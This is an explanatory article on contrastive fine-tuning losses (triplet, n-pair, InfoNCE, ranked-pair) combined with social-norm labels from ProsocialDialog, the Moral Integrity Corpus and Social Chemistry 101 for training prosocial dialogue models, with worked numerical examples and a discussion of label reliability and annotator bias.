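# Contrastive losses with social-norm labels for steering language models toward prosocial responses

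## Fine-tuning, imitation and the case for showing a model bad responses

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then shape its behaviour by training it on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect conversations with good replies and train the model to give those replies a higher probability. Contrastive fine-tuning adds bad replies and a loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) that trains the model to separate good replies from bad ones. To teach a chatbot to behave decently, developers can sort replies into good and bad using social-norm labels, which record whether an utterance is socially acceptable, how unacceptable it is, or which norm it is judged by. Das and Srihari (2024) ran the main experiment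 on this combination in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, mostly with models that are very small by 2026 standards.

In one of Das and Srihari's examples, a speaker plans to keep the money if a clerk accidentally hands over an extra twenty dollars in change. The remark comes with a rule of thumb (RoT), a one-sentence social norm for the situation: "It's good to be honest." COSMO-3B, a dialogue model with three billion parameters, replied, "That's a good idea. it's important to be honest with people." After contrastive training, the same model replied "That's a bad idea", followed by the same sentence about honesty. Only one word in eleven changed, but the first reply endorses the plan and the second rejects it. Das and Srihari chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But COSMO's developers had already trained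 the model on ProsocialDialog, the dataset the speaker's remark comes from, and imitating good replies had not prevented this error.

A reply is "prosocial" here if it follows social norms and encourages the other speaker to follow them too. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built the *ProsocialDialog* dataset because most dialogue systems of the time ignored problematic remarks or passively agreed with them. A refusal would not be prosocial. The speaker with the twenty dollars has asked for nothing, so "I can't help with that" would not change the speaker's plan. Changing the subject, as some earlier systems did with canned lines, would not change it either. Avoiding toxic words is also not enough, since any filter for slurs or threats would allow "That's a good idea."

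A prosocial reply does not have to be a correction. In another of Das and Srihari's cases, someone describes a driver in the next car opening the door and throwing up everywhere. A small model trained with ordinary fine-tuning answered "You should be so mad at them", while the contrastively trained version offered sympathy and asked what the person had done.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

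A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

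Here $x$ is the conversation, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In an invented example, suppose each word is one token and, after the speaker's remark, the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.3, then "a" 0.6, then "bad" 0.2, then "idea" 0.9. "That's a bad idea" then has probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.032. If "good" has probability 0.4 in the third position and the other probabilities are the same, "That's a good idea" is twice as likely.

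Long products of small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so training works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the example response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss for "That's a bad idea" is about 3.43, and it would reach zero only if the model were certain of every word. *CONT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which presents a contrastive method for text generation, starts from this formula. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the same formula, averaged over the training data, for current safety training, in which developers mix ordinary examples with toxic prompts and safe refusals.

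### What the loss leaves out

Only the tokens of the example response appear in the formula. Training affects other responses indirectly, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one and raising the probability of "bad" must lower that of something else. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of any token other than the example's is that token's current probability. So if "good" has a probability of 0.4 and "terrible" 0.05, a training step pushes the score of "good" down eight times as hard. "Good" should go down, but "That's a terrible idea" would have been a fine reply, and "terrible" would have been pushed down harder than "good" if it had been the likelier word. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the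 same criticism of the loss in general, that it maximises the likelihood of the observed data and disregards other plausible responses. The loss also doesn't distinguish between degrees of badness, such as between a reply that congratulates the speaker and one that suggests robbing the till.

There is a less obvious problem when good and bad replies share most of their words. Training on "That's a bad idea" also makes the model more confident of "That's", "a" and "idea", and the unsocial reply needs those words too. Continuing with invented figures:

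| | "That's" | "a" | third word | "idea" | whole phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "bad", before SFT | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.032 |
| "good", before SFT | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.065 |
| "bad", after SFT | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.152 |
| "good", after SFT | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.114 |

The word "good" has become less likely in its position, and the prosocial phrase has become more likely than the unsocial one. Even so, the model is almost twice as likely as before to produce "That's a good idea".

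Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, observed this kind of rise in a real model. They used a dataset of paired replies in which people had marked one reply of each pair as better. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the preferred replies and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. Both probabilities rose together, and the rejected replies sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. They attribute this to SFT teaching the model the domain of dialogue, which includes the rejected replies, with no term in the loss to penalise them. This was a pilot study on one small, old model, and the size of the effect may well differ in a large one, but the loss would still lack that penalty.

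The SFT loss cannot fall below zero, so training on good examples has a natural stopping point. Reversing the sign for bad examples gives a loss that can fall forever as the model makes those responses ever less likely, and this can damage its other responses too, which is why people leave bad examples out. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as the simple way to avoid such a collapse, which means dropping the negative examples and giving every remaining one the same positive weight. It also notes that good examples of hard cases may be scarce and that finding more takes effort.

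Imitation alone can be effective against toxic prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. But openly toxic prompts are probably easier to handle than the remark about the clerk, which is not toxic and for which a refusal would not be a good answer.

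### Exposure bias

Another gap in SFT is that the model learns to predict each token from the example's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors would quickly accumulate.

A model's errors can grow with the square of the length of its text. Suppose that at each step the model makes its first error with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and then, because it has not practiced recovering, keeps making errors to the end. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, this bound is 0.55 for ten steps and 2.1 for twenty, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) takes this quadratic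 growth from a 2011 analysis of imitation learning by Ross and colleagues and extends the argument to dialogues of many turns. In the 2011 analysis, an expert can reduce the growth to linear by correcting the learner in situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

Current models still show the mismatch. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small "student" model, on reasoning texts by much larger "teacher" models. They then compared the student's next-token probabilities when it continued the teacher's text with those when it continued its own. The difference grew as the text got longer. Training the student on its own text removes this mismatch but creates another, because the teacher must evaluate flawed reasoning unlike anything it would write. Its feedback mostly lowers the probability of the student's tokens without indicating better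 ones.

Errors have much less room to accumulate in an eleven-word reply than in long reasoning, so for prosocial dialogue, exposure bias probably matters more across the turns of a conversation than within a single reply. Still, COSMO's answer about the clerk looks like a small instance of it. After producing "good", the model continued with a sentence that fits the rule of thumb but contradicts its own opening, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that training on reference text alone keeps a model in a "comfort zone", away from states where it would have to correct its course.

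Showing a model bad responses makes it familiar with its own mistakes only if the model produced those responses. An and colleagues take many of their negative examples from the model's own latest outputs for this reason. Bad replies from a person or another model may still teach it what to avoid.

### Replies as vectors

The contrastive loss that Das and Srihari use does not compare the probabilities of responses. It compares vectors. Inside a model each token becomes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and averaging the lists over a text gives one vector, or representation, for the whole text. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

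$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In a simplified example, the vectors have only three entries, of which the first two reflect the topic and the third reflects approval or disapproval of the plan. Real entries rarely have such clear meanings. If the "bad idea" reply is (4, 3, 1) and the "good idea" reply is (4, 3, −1), the numerator is 16 + 9 − 1 = 24 and each vector has length √26. The similarity is therefore 24/26, or about 0.92, even though the replies give opposite verdicts.

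Real embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, behave much like the toy. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave nine of them the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", along with a close paraphrase and a plain negation. The paraphrase's similarity to the original was between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation's was between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models put the negation closer to the original, and the ninth scored the two equally. On a larger set of sentence pairs that people had judged almost equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in only 77% of cases.

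The clerk replies differ by an antonym, which seems to be harder for models to detect than a "not". *ALEE (2026)*, which tests embedding models on pairs of sentences with one small change, found explicit negation the easiest change to detect. Antonyms were harder, and no model was perfect. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, also found that antonyms moved sentence vectors less than they had expected, and they suspect this is because the two sentences share many words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the deeper reason that models learn words from their contexts, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts.

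The model does encode the distinction, however. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that in the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1, cosine similarity hardly separated synonyms from antonyms beyond the first layer, but a simple classifier on the same models' internal vectors could pick out antonyms, almost perfectly in Llama. That work concerns pairs of words, and whole replies may behave differently. If the result carries over, the model already represents the difference between approval and disapproval, and contrastive training only has to make the similarity score reflect it.

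The source of the vectors depends on the model's design. An encoder-decoder model processes the whole input with an encoder and generates the output with a separate decoder, while a decoder-only model does both in a single part. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that each token in an encoder can draw on the words before and after it, while a token in a decoder-only model can draw only on what came before. An encoder is therefore a natural place to get one vector for a whole conversation, and Das and Srihari limited their method to encoder-decoder models, mainly T5-base with 220 million parameters.

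Most language models are now decoder-only. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) credit this shift mainly to the success of the GPT models. They compared the two designs at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently during pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks.

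### The contrastive idea

Contrastive training uses an anchor (here the conversation), a positive (a reply that should lie close to it) and a negative (a reply that should lie further away). In the toy space, the conversation about the clerk might start at (4, 3, 0), where its similarity to both replies is 0.98. If training moves it to (4, 3, 2), its similarity to "That's a bad idea" stays at 0.98 and its similarity to "That's a good idea" drops to 0.84. (In a real model all three vectors move, since the same parameters produce them.) Contrastive losses differ in how many negatives they compare at once and in whether they treat some as worse than others. Das and Srihari add their contrastive loss to the SFT loss because the model still has to learn to write the reply. A person or a classifier has to label "That's a good idea" as the negative before training starts.

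## How responses are labelled with social norms

Most norm labels come from paid online workers. A worker reads a situation or a chatbot's reply, writes the rule of thumb it brings to mind, and rates how acceptable the behaviour is or how serious it would be to break the rule. If several workers judge the same text, the researchers merge their votes into one label. They can then train a classifier to label text that no worker has read. Das and Srihari used two such datasets, ProsocialDialog and the Moral Integrity Corpus. Both use the rule-of-thumb format of an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry 101.

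### Writing and rating the rules

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums (one for confessions, one where people ask whether they have behaved badly), the headlines of the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of everyday stories. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, make sense without the situation, and be neither too vague nor too specific. For someone who hadn't tipped a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" was too specific, and a rule that people usually needn't tip cashiers in shops was about right.

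The workers wrote 292,000 rules, and rules for the same situation can conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is that injuring people is wrong, another is that stealing is wrong, and a third is that wanting revenge is acceptable.

Workers then broke each rule down into its action and its judgement and rated it on 12 dimensions, including legality, cultural pressure, the share of people who would probably agree, and a social judgement on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For the social judgement, workers recorded what the rule expressed, not their own opinion. If they thought a rule was controversial, they gave it a low agreement estimate. The dataset therefore keeps a contested rule's verdict and records the controversy separately, so a developer who uses only the verdict loses that information.

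Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 of these breakdowns, an average of 1.25 per rule, so most rules have ratings from only one worker. They report no overall coefficient of agreement between workers.

### Rules for a chatbot's replies

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, applied the format to chatbots. They gave questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to three systems (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo) and kept replies with some moral content. For each of 38,000 question-reply pairs, three workers independently wrote a rule, which produced 99,000 distinct rules. Each worker recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule, estimated what share of the world's people would accept the rule, and rated how serious it would be to break it, from 1 to 5. They also wrote a better answer to the question and classified the rule using "moral foundations", a psychological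 theory that sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty.

In one pair, a chatbot says it smokes marijuana illegally because it helps with anxiety. The reply violates the rule "Breaking the law is wrong" but is consistent with "It's okay to try recreational drugs." The developer's choice of rule determines whether the reply should serve as a positive or a negative in contrastive training.

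The severity rating measures how bad it would be to break the rule, whether or not the reply breaks it. For example, a chatbot reply that refuses a million dollars to kill a loved one agrees with the rule, but its severity rating is still 5. A developer looking for bad replies in the corpus therefore has to select for both high severity and disagreement with the rule. Das and Srihari used the corpus to train a model that writes unsocial replies, and they describe selecting utterances with a severity "greater than five". However, the scale only runs from 1 to 5, and they do not mention the agreement label. They may have meant the top of the scale, but it is unclear which replies they used as examples of bad behaviour.

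Ziems and colleagues had new workers rate the rules out of context and found intraclass correlations between 0.42 and 0.72, which they call fair to moderate. (A value of 1 would mean that raters agreed fully about each rule.) Agreement looked weaker when they compared people with trained classifiers. Human ratings correlated with the reference ratings at only 0.30 for severity and 0.17 for the share of people who would accept the rule, while the best classifier reached 0.59 and 0.44. The classifier probably did better because it had learned how the whole pool of workers typically rated rules, which one person cannot know.

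### Five safety classes from three votes

Kim and colleagues built the ProsocialDialog dataset by having GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write the lines of a speaker who says problematic things, while workers wrote the prosocial replies. The dataset has 58,000 dialogues with 331,000 utterances, 160,000 distinct rules of thumb and 497,000 safety labels with written reasons. The 212 workers lived in the United States and Canada.

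Three workers judged each labelled utterance as "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention". Caution is for remarks that may be unethical, rude, toxic or biased. Intervention is for medical emergencies, self-harm and immediate danger, where a person should get help from other people and not only from a chatbot. The votes then determine one of five classes:

| Votes for "needs intervention" | Votes for "needs caution" | Class |
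| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Casual |
| 0 | 1 | Possibly needs caution |
| 0 | 2 | Probably needs caution |
| 0 | 3 | Needs caution |
| 1 or more | any | Needs intervention |

Agreement between the workers was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With only three votes, a remark's class therefore depends a good deal on which workers happen to vote. Suppose four in five workers would vote "needs caution" on some remark and the fifth would vote "casual". Three workers picked at random will all vote "needs caution" with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Exactly two will do so with probability 38%, one with 10% and none with 1%. The same remark can end up in any of four classes, and even a perfect classifier could not predict its class more than 51% of the time.

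The number of votes also measures how many workers saw a problem, not how bad they thought it was. Three workers may all find a remark slightly rude, which puts it in "needs caution", while a much nastier remark that one of them misreads gets only "probably needs caution". Das and Srihari nevertheless treat the classes as a ranking of how much caution a case needs. A single vote for intervention overrides the other two, which makes sense if missing an emergency is the worst error, but it also causes more false alarms. If each worker wrongly voted for intervention 2% of the time, about 6% of harmless remarks would be put in the most serious class.

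### Labels for users, applied to replies

These classes indicate how carefully a chatbot should respond to what a user has just said, and were never meant to grade the chatbot's replies. The size of the dataset confirms this, because 497,000 labels at three per utterance cover about 166,000 utterances, half of the total. The other half, the prosocial replies, has no safety labels.

The difference matters most for "needs intervention". A user who writes "My father has collapsed and isn't breathing" needs intervention but has done nothing unsocial. Yet Das and Srihari use utterances from this class as reference examples when they select unsocial replies, because they consider these utterances the "most unsocial". They also measure success by the share of a model's replies that a classifier puts in each class. It is hard to know which class would be right for a reply such as "Call an ambulance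 now".

Replies also depend on context more than opening remarks do. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, a chatbot asked about its latest romantic interest replies, "I discovered how much I love my sister", which would be a sweet thing to say in another context. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2022) presents DiaSafety, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots containing behaviour that is unsafe only in context. Existing safety tools failed badly on it. A classifier trained on such data would arguably have suited Das and Srihari's purpose better.

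The classes still carry some information about replies, despite the mismatch between replies and users' remarks. Das and Srihari had people check the classifier on 100 generated replies from each of four models. Their agreement with the classifier, measured by kappa (like alpha, 0 at chance and 1 if perfect), ranged from 0.48 for GPT2-XL to 0.67 for BlenderBot. ProsocialDialog's workers agreed with one another about as well.

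### From labels to classifiers

Kim and colleagues built Canary, a model that takes a conversation and generates a safety class and a rule of thumb. Canary was slightly more accurate when they started from Delphi, a model already trained on moral judgements, than from T5, a general-purpose language model. The Delphi version assigned the right class to 77.1% of test utterances, and the T5 version to 73.4%.

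*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model that responds to descriptions of behaviour with verdicts such as "It's rude". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million judgements from five existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101. Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus could also search Social Chemistry 101 for example rules while writing their own. Because of this shared source, if a classifier first trained on the Norm Bank agrees with the Moral Integrity Corpus labels, that is weaker confirmation of the labels than if the two datasets were independent.

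Das and Srihari trained two classifiers, both starting from a small T5 model already trained on the Norm Bank. The five-class classifier generates a class and a rule, much as Canary does, and was right on 76.7% of ProsocialDialog's test set. About 42% of the dataset's labelled utterances are in the "needs caution" class, so always choosing that class would give an accuracy of about 42%. The 76.7% result is respectable given how much chance affects the labels.

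The binary classifier, which sorts text into "social" and "unsocial", was right 79.2% of the time. It matters more for contrastive training, because its estimated probability of "social" is the prosocial score that helps to rank replies. But its accuracy is harder to interpret, because Das and Srihari do not explain how they reduced five classes to two, and accuracy depends on the proportion of test items in each class. If three quarters of the items were unsocial, a classifier that always answered "unsocial" would score 75%.

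Contrastive training compares replies, so what counts is how often the classifier puts two of them in the right order. Take one social and one unsocial reply, and suppose that the classifier is wrong about each with probability 0.208, independently of the other:

| Outcome | Probability | Effect on the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right about both | 0.792² = 62.7% | Correct order |
| Wrong about one | 2 × 0.792 × 0.208 = 32.9% | Same label, so no order |
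| Wrong about both | 0.208² = 4.3% | Reversed order |

The labels alone would thus order fewer than two thirds of such pairs correctly. Das and Srihari use the classifier's probabilities, which can still separate two replies with the same label. If the probabilities ordered these pairs no better than chance, half of the 32.9% would be reversed, bringing the total reversed to 20.8%, the same as the error rate for single replies. They probably do better, because classifiers tend to be less confident when wrong.

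Independence is an optimistic assumption for replies like "That's a good idea" and "That's a bad idea", because a classifier that overlooks the one word that differs will give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. The 79.2% comes from ProsocialDialog's own test set, so accuracy on model-written replies may be lower.

### Whose norms

Norm labels record the labellers' opinions. Of the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. All 186 workers for the Moral Integrity Corpus were in the United States, and only a quarter leaned conservative. When Ziems and colleagues gave them a questionnaire, liberals put care and fairness above other moral concerns, while conservatives weighted the concerns more evenly. A pool with more conservatives would probably have written different rules.

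In *NLPositionality*, Santy and Liang (2023) measured this bias by asking volunteers from many backgrounds to judge items from existing datasets for social acceptability and hate speech, then comparing their answers with the datasets' labels and with models' predictions. The labels and predictions agreed most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and least with non-binary people and non-native English speakers.

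Forbes and colleagues did find that demographics made little difference when 50 workers rated each of 400 rules. Women and city dwellers expected somewhat more people to agree with a judgement, but the coefficients were only about 0.1 or less, and the effects on the social judgement itself were weaker still. However, workers were supposed to record the rule's judgement rather than their own, which left little room for them to differ. Nearly all of them also lived in one country, so their ratings reveal little about variation between countries. Later users of the data cannot easily check the finding because the public version lacks the workers' demographics. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which reused the 400 rules, had to request them from the dataset's creators.

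Delphi has drawn the sharpest criticism. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to its public website soon got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and that a disclaimer appeared within days. Delphi also labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

Delphi's developers call it a descriptive model, meaning that it reports what people think and does not prescribe what is right. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reply that any system that answers a new question with "It's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. A single verdict cannot show that people disagree, as a survey can. Talat and colleagues also object to averaging present opinion, because they think people arrive at ethical standards through debate and by dissenting from accepted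 norms, and an average leaves that process out. An average would presumably have counted against many minority views that later prevailed. Some of Delphi's judgements are not moral ones, such as its answer of "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

The datasets' creators anticipated much of this. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking North America and give the example of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, which is normal in some cultures and not in others. Ziems and colleagues write that their rules are not universally binding, and that they recorded severity and expected consensus because people differ. They intend the corpus for explaining the moral assumptions in a chatbot's replies, and leave moderation decisions to experts. Delphi's developers acknowledge that it is biased and focused on the United States, and present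 it as a first step. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add that millions of people already use AI outputs to help them make decisions. If so, a model without explicit moral training would still influence people's choices, through norms that nobody had examined.

These replies are a better defence of the datasets than of training on them. In contrastive training, the developer uses the labels to rank responses from better to worse. This makes the labels prescriptive, as Talat and colleagues argue, and the ranking leaves out the disagreement that Forbes and Ziems deliberately recorded. A developer could train only on rules that nearly everyone accepts, but the available estimates of acceptance are guesses by the same narrow pool of workers, and the correlation of 0.17 suggests that the guesses are poor. The developer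 could also infer norms from the group that will use the chatbot.

How much this matters depends on the conversation. Few cultures are likely to approve of keeping the clerk's twenty dollars, but cultures probably differ more on whether strangers may discipline other people's children. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains a rule against this, and the worker who rated that rule guessed that only about half the world would agree.

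## Contrastive losses, from triplets to n-pairs

Once the reply "That's a good idea" is labeled unsocial, a contrastive loss can compare its similarity to the conversation with that of a better reply. Let $a$, $p$ and $n_1, n_2, \dots$ be the vectors of the anchor (the conversation), the positive and the negatives. The positive's similarity to the anchor is $s^+ = \cos(a, p)$, and the $i$-th negative's is $s_i = \cos(a, n_i)$. Training should make $s^+$ larger than every $s_i$.

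### The triplet margin loss

The simplest loss compares the positive with one negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max(0,\; s_i - s^+ + m)$$

The margin $m$ is the amount by which the positive's cosine must exceed the negative's. If the cosines are 0.6 for the positive and 0.5 for the negative, the difference is 0.1, so a margin of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.1. Once the difference reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the model.

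In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used this loss to train a face-recognition system at Google. The anchor and positive were photos of the same person, and the negative was a photo of someone else. They used squared distances, which equal 2 − 2cos for vectors of length one, so their margin of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in cosine similarity. They preferred this loss to an older one because the older one pulls all photos of a person towards a single point. The same reasoning applies to replies, since sympathy, a question and a gentle objection may all be prosocial answers to the same remark, and their vectors need not be close together.

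*Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* (Sohn, 2016) argues that triplets have two weaknesses. First, a training step that moves the anchor away from one negative may leave it close to many others. Second, late in training, the negative in most randomly chosen triplets is already farther from the anchor than the positive by the required margin, so these triplets contribute nothing.

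### Many negatives at once

Sohn's n-pair loss compares the positive with $N-1$ negatives in a single expression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{n-pair}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \exp(a \cdot n_i - a \cdot p)\Big) = -\log \frac{\exp(a \cdot p)}{\exp(a \cdot p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \exp(a \cdot n_i)}$$

The dot product $a \cdot p$ is the numerator of the cosine formula, so it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. The form on the right is the softmax that language models use to choose a token, applied to whole candidates. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss is near zero when that share is near one.

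Giving each of $N$ anchors its own positive and $N-1$ negatives would take $N(N+1)$ vectors, or 5,256 for $N$ = 72. Sohn instead fills a batch with $N$ matching pairs and uses the positives of the other pairs as negatives, which takes only $2N$ vectors, or 144. On photos of 333 car models, training with triplets gave 70.2% recognition accuracy, or 83.2% with a search for difficult negatives. The n-pair loss reached 88.4% without such a search. A variant that used the same batches but a separate logarithm for each negative reached 86.8%, so comparing the negatives jointly seems to have helped a little.

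InfoNCE has the same softmax form. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it without a temperature. The version now common divides cosine similarities by a temperature $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_i \exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

Cosines range only from −1 to 1. Without the temperature, the loss with 15 negatives could therefore not fall below log(1 + 15e⁻²), about 1.11, even if the positive pointed in the same direction as the anchor and every negative pointed in the opposite direction. Sohn avoided cosines in training for a similar reason. Dividing by 0.1 widens the range to between −10 and 10. In an image-recognition test from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), a temperature of 0.1 gave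 64.4% accuracy, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that if a model minimises InfoNCE perfectly on randomly drawn negatives, a candidate's exponentiated score becomes proportional to its probability given the anchor divided by its overall probability. If a certain reply makes up 2% of answers to remarks like the one about the clerk and 0.1% of all answers, its ratio is 20. A bland "I see" that makes up 2% of answers everywhere has a ratio of 1. Training therefore rewards relevance. If all the negatives are prosocial replies to other conversations, the loss doesn't measure whether a reply follows norms, and a relevant unsocial reply could score as well as a prosocial one. To teach norms, developers need some negatives that are unsocial replies to the same conversation.

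### A worked example

Suppose the conversation about the clerk has a cosine of 0.6 with the positive, "That's a bad idea", and 0.5 with a negative, "That's a good idea". Two replies to other conversations serve as further negatives, with cosines of 0.1 and −0.2. The temperature is 0.1. The table gives each candidate's softmax share and the slope of the loss with respect to its cosine. Training raises the cosine when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. The last column sums three triplet losses, one per negative, with a margin of 0.2.

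| Candidate | Cosine | exp(cosine/0.1) | Softmax share | InfoNCE slope | Triplet slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That's a bad idea" (positive) | 0.6 | 403.4 | 0.727 | −2.73 | −1 |
| "That's a good idea" | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.268 | 2.68 | 1 |
| Reply to another conversation | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Reply to another conversation | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0 |

The InfoNCE loss is −log 0.727, or about 0.32. A model that scored all four candidates equally would have a loss of log 4, or 1.39. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) showed that the slope of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity score is that negative's softmax share divided by the temperature. They also showed that the pull on the positive equals the total push on the negatives. In the example, 98% of that push falls on "That's a good idea".

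The triplet losses push only on that reply, and InfoNCE pushes mostly on it too, so the two methods differ here mainly in how hard they push. If the unsocial reply moved up to 0.7, above the positive, its InfoNCE slope would rise from 2.68 to 7.3, while its triplet slope would stay at 1. If it fell to 0.4, its triplet slope would drop to zero, while its InfoNCE slope would still be about 1.2.

The temperature controls how concentrated the push is. At a temperature of 1, the three negatives would receive 46%, 31% and 23% of it. Wang and Liu show that as the temperature approaches zero, InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with no margin that acts only on the nearest negative. As the temperature approaches infinity, all negatives receive the same push. In their image experiments, the model learned nothing useful with the zero-temperature loss. The equal-push loss performed clearly worse than ordinary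 InfoNCE, but it became competitive once they removed the easy negatives.

### The ranked-pair margin loss

Only one candidate counts as right in InfoNCE, and the rest are equally wrong. In translation, a sentence with one poor word choice and a translation of some other sentence would carry the same label. An and colleagues designed CoNT, their method for text generation, around this objection. They rank all the candidates for an input from best to worst, with the human reference among them, and add up a margin loss over every pair:

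$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranked}} = \sum_{j<k} \max\big(0,\; s_{(k)} - s_{(j)} + \gamma\,(k - j)\big)$$

Here $s_{(j)}$ is the cosine similarity between the input and the candidate ranked $j$-th, where rank 1 is the best. The margin is the difference in rank multiplied by a constant $\gamma$, which An and colleagues set to 0.01. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, with margins ranging from 0.01 for adjacent candidates to 0.15 for the pair made up of the best and worst.

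An and colleagues call this an "N-Pairs" loss, but unlike Sohn's n-pair loss, it contains no softmax. It is closer to Sohn's variant with a separate term for each negative, but it also compares the negatives with one another and requires larger margins for larger differences in rank.

In the worked example, if the ranking follows the order of the cosines, every lead is larger than its margin and the ranked-pair loss is zero. Ranking by social acceptability might instead put "That's a good idea" last, below the two off-topic replies. Two of the six pairs would then be in the wrong order, with losses of 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.42 and 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.71, which add up to 1.13. Training would lower the similarity of the unsocial reply, as it should, but would also raise that of both off-topic replies. The InfoNCE loss is 0.32 under either ranking.

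To rank translations automatically, An and colleagues use scores such as BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (q_1\, q_2\, q_3\, q_4)^{1/4}$$

The fraction $q_1$ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, $q_2$ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. $B$ is less than 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set.

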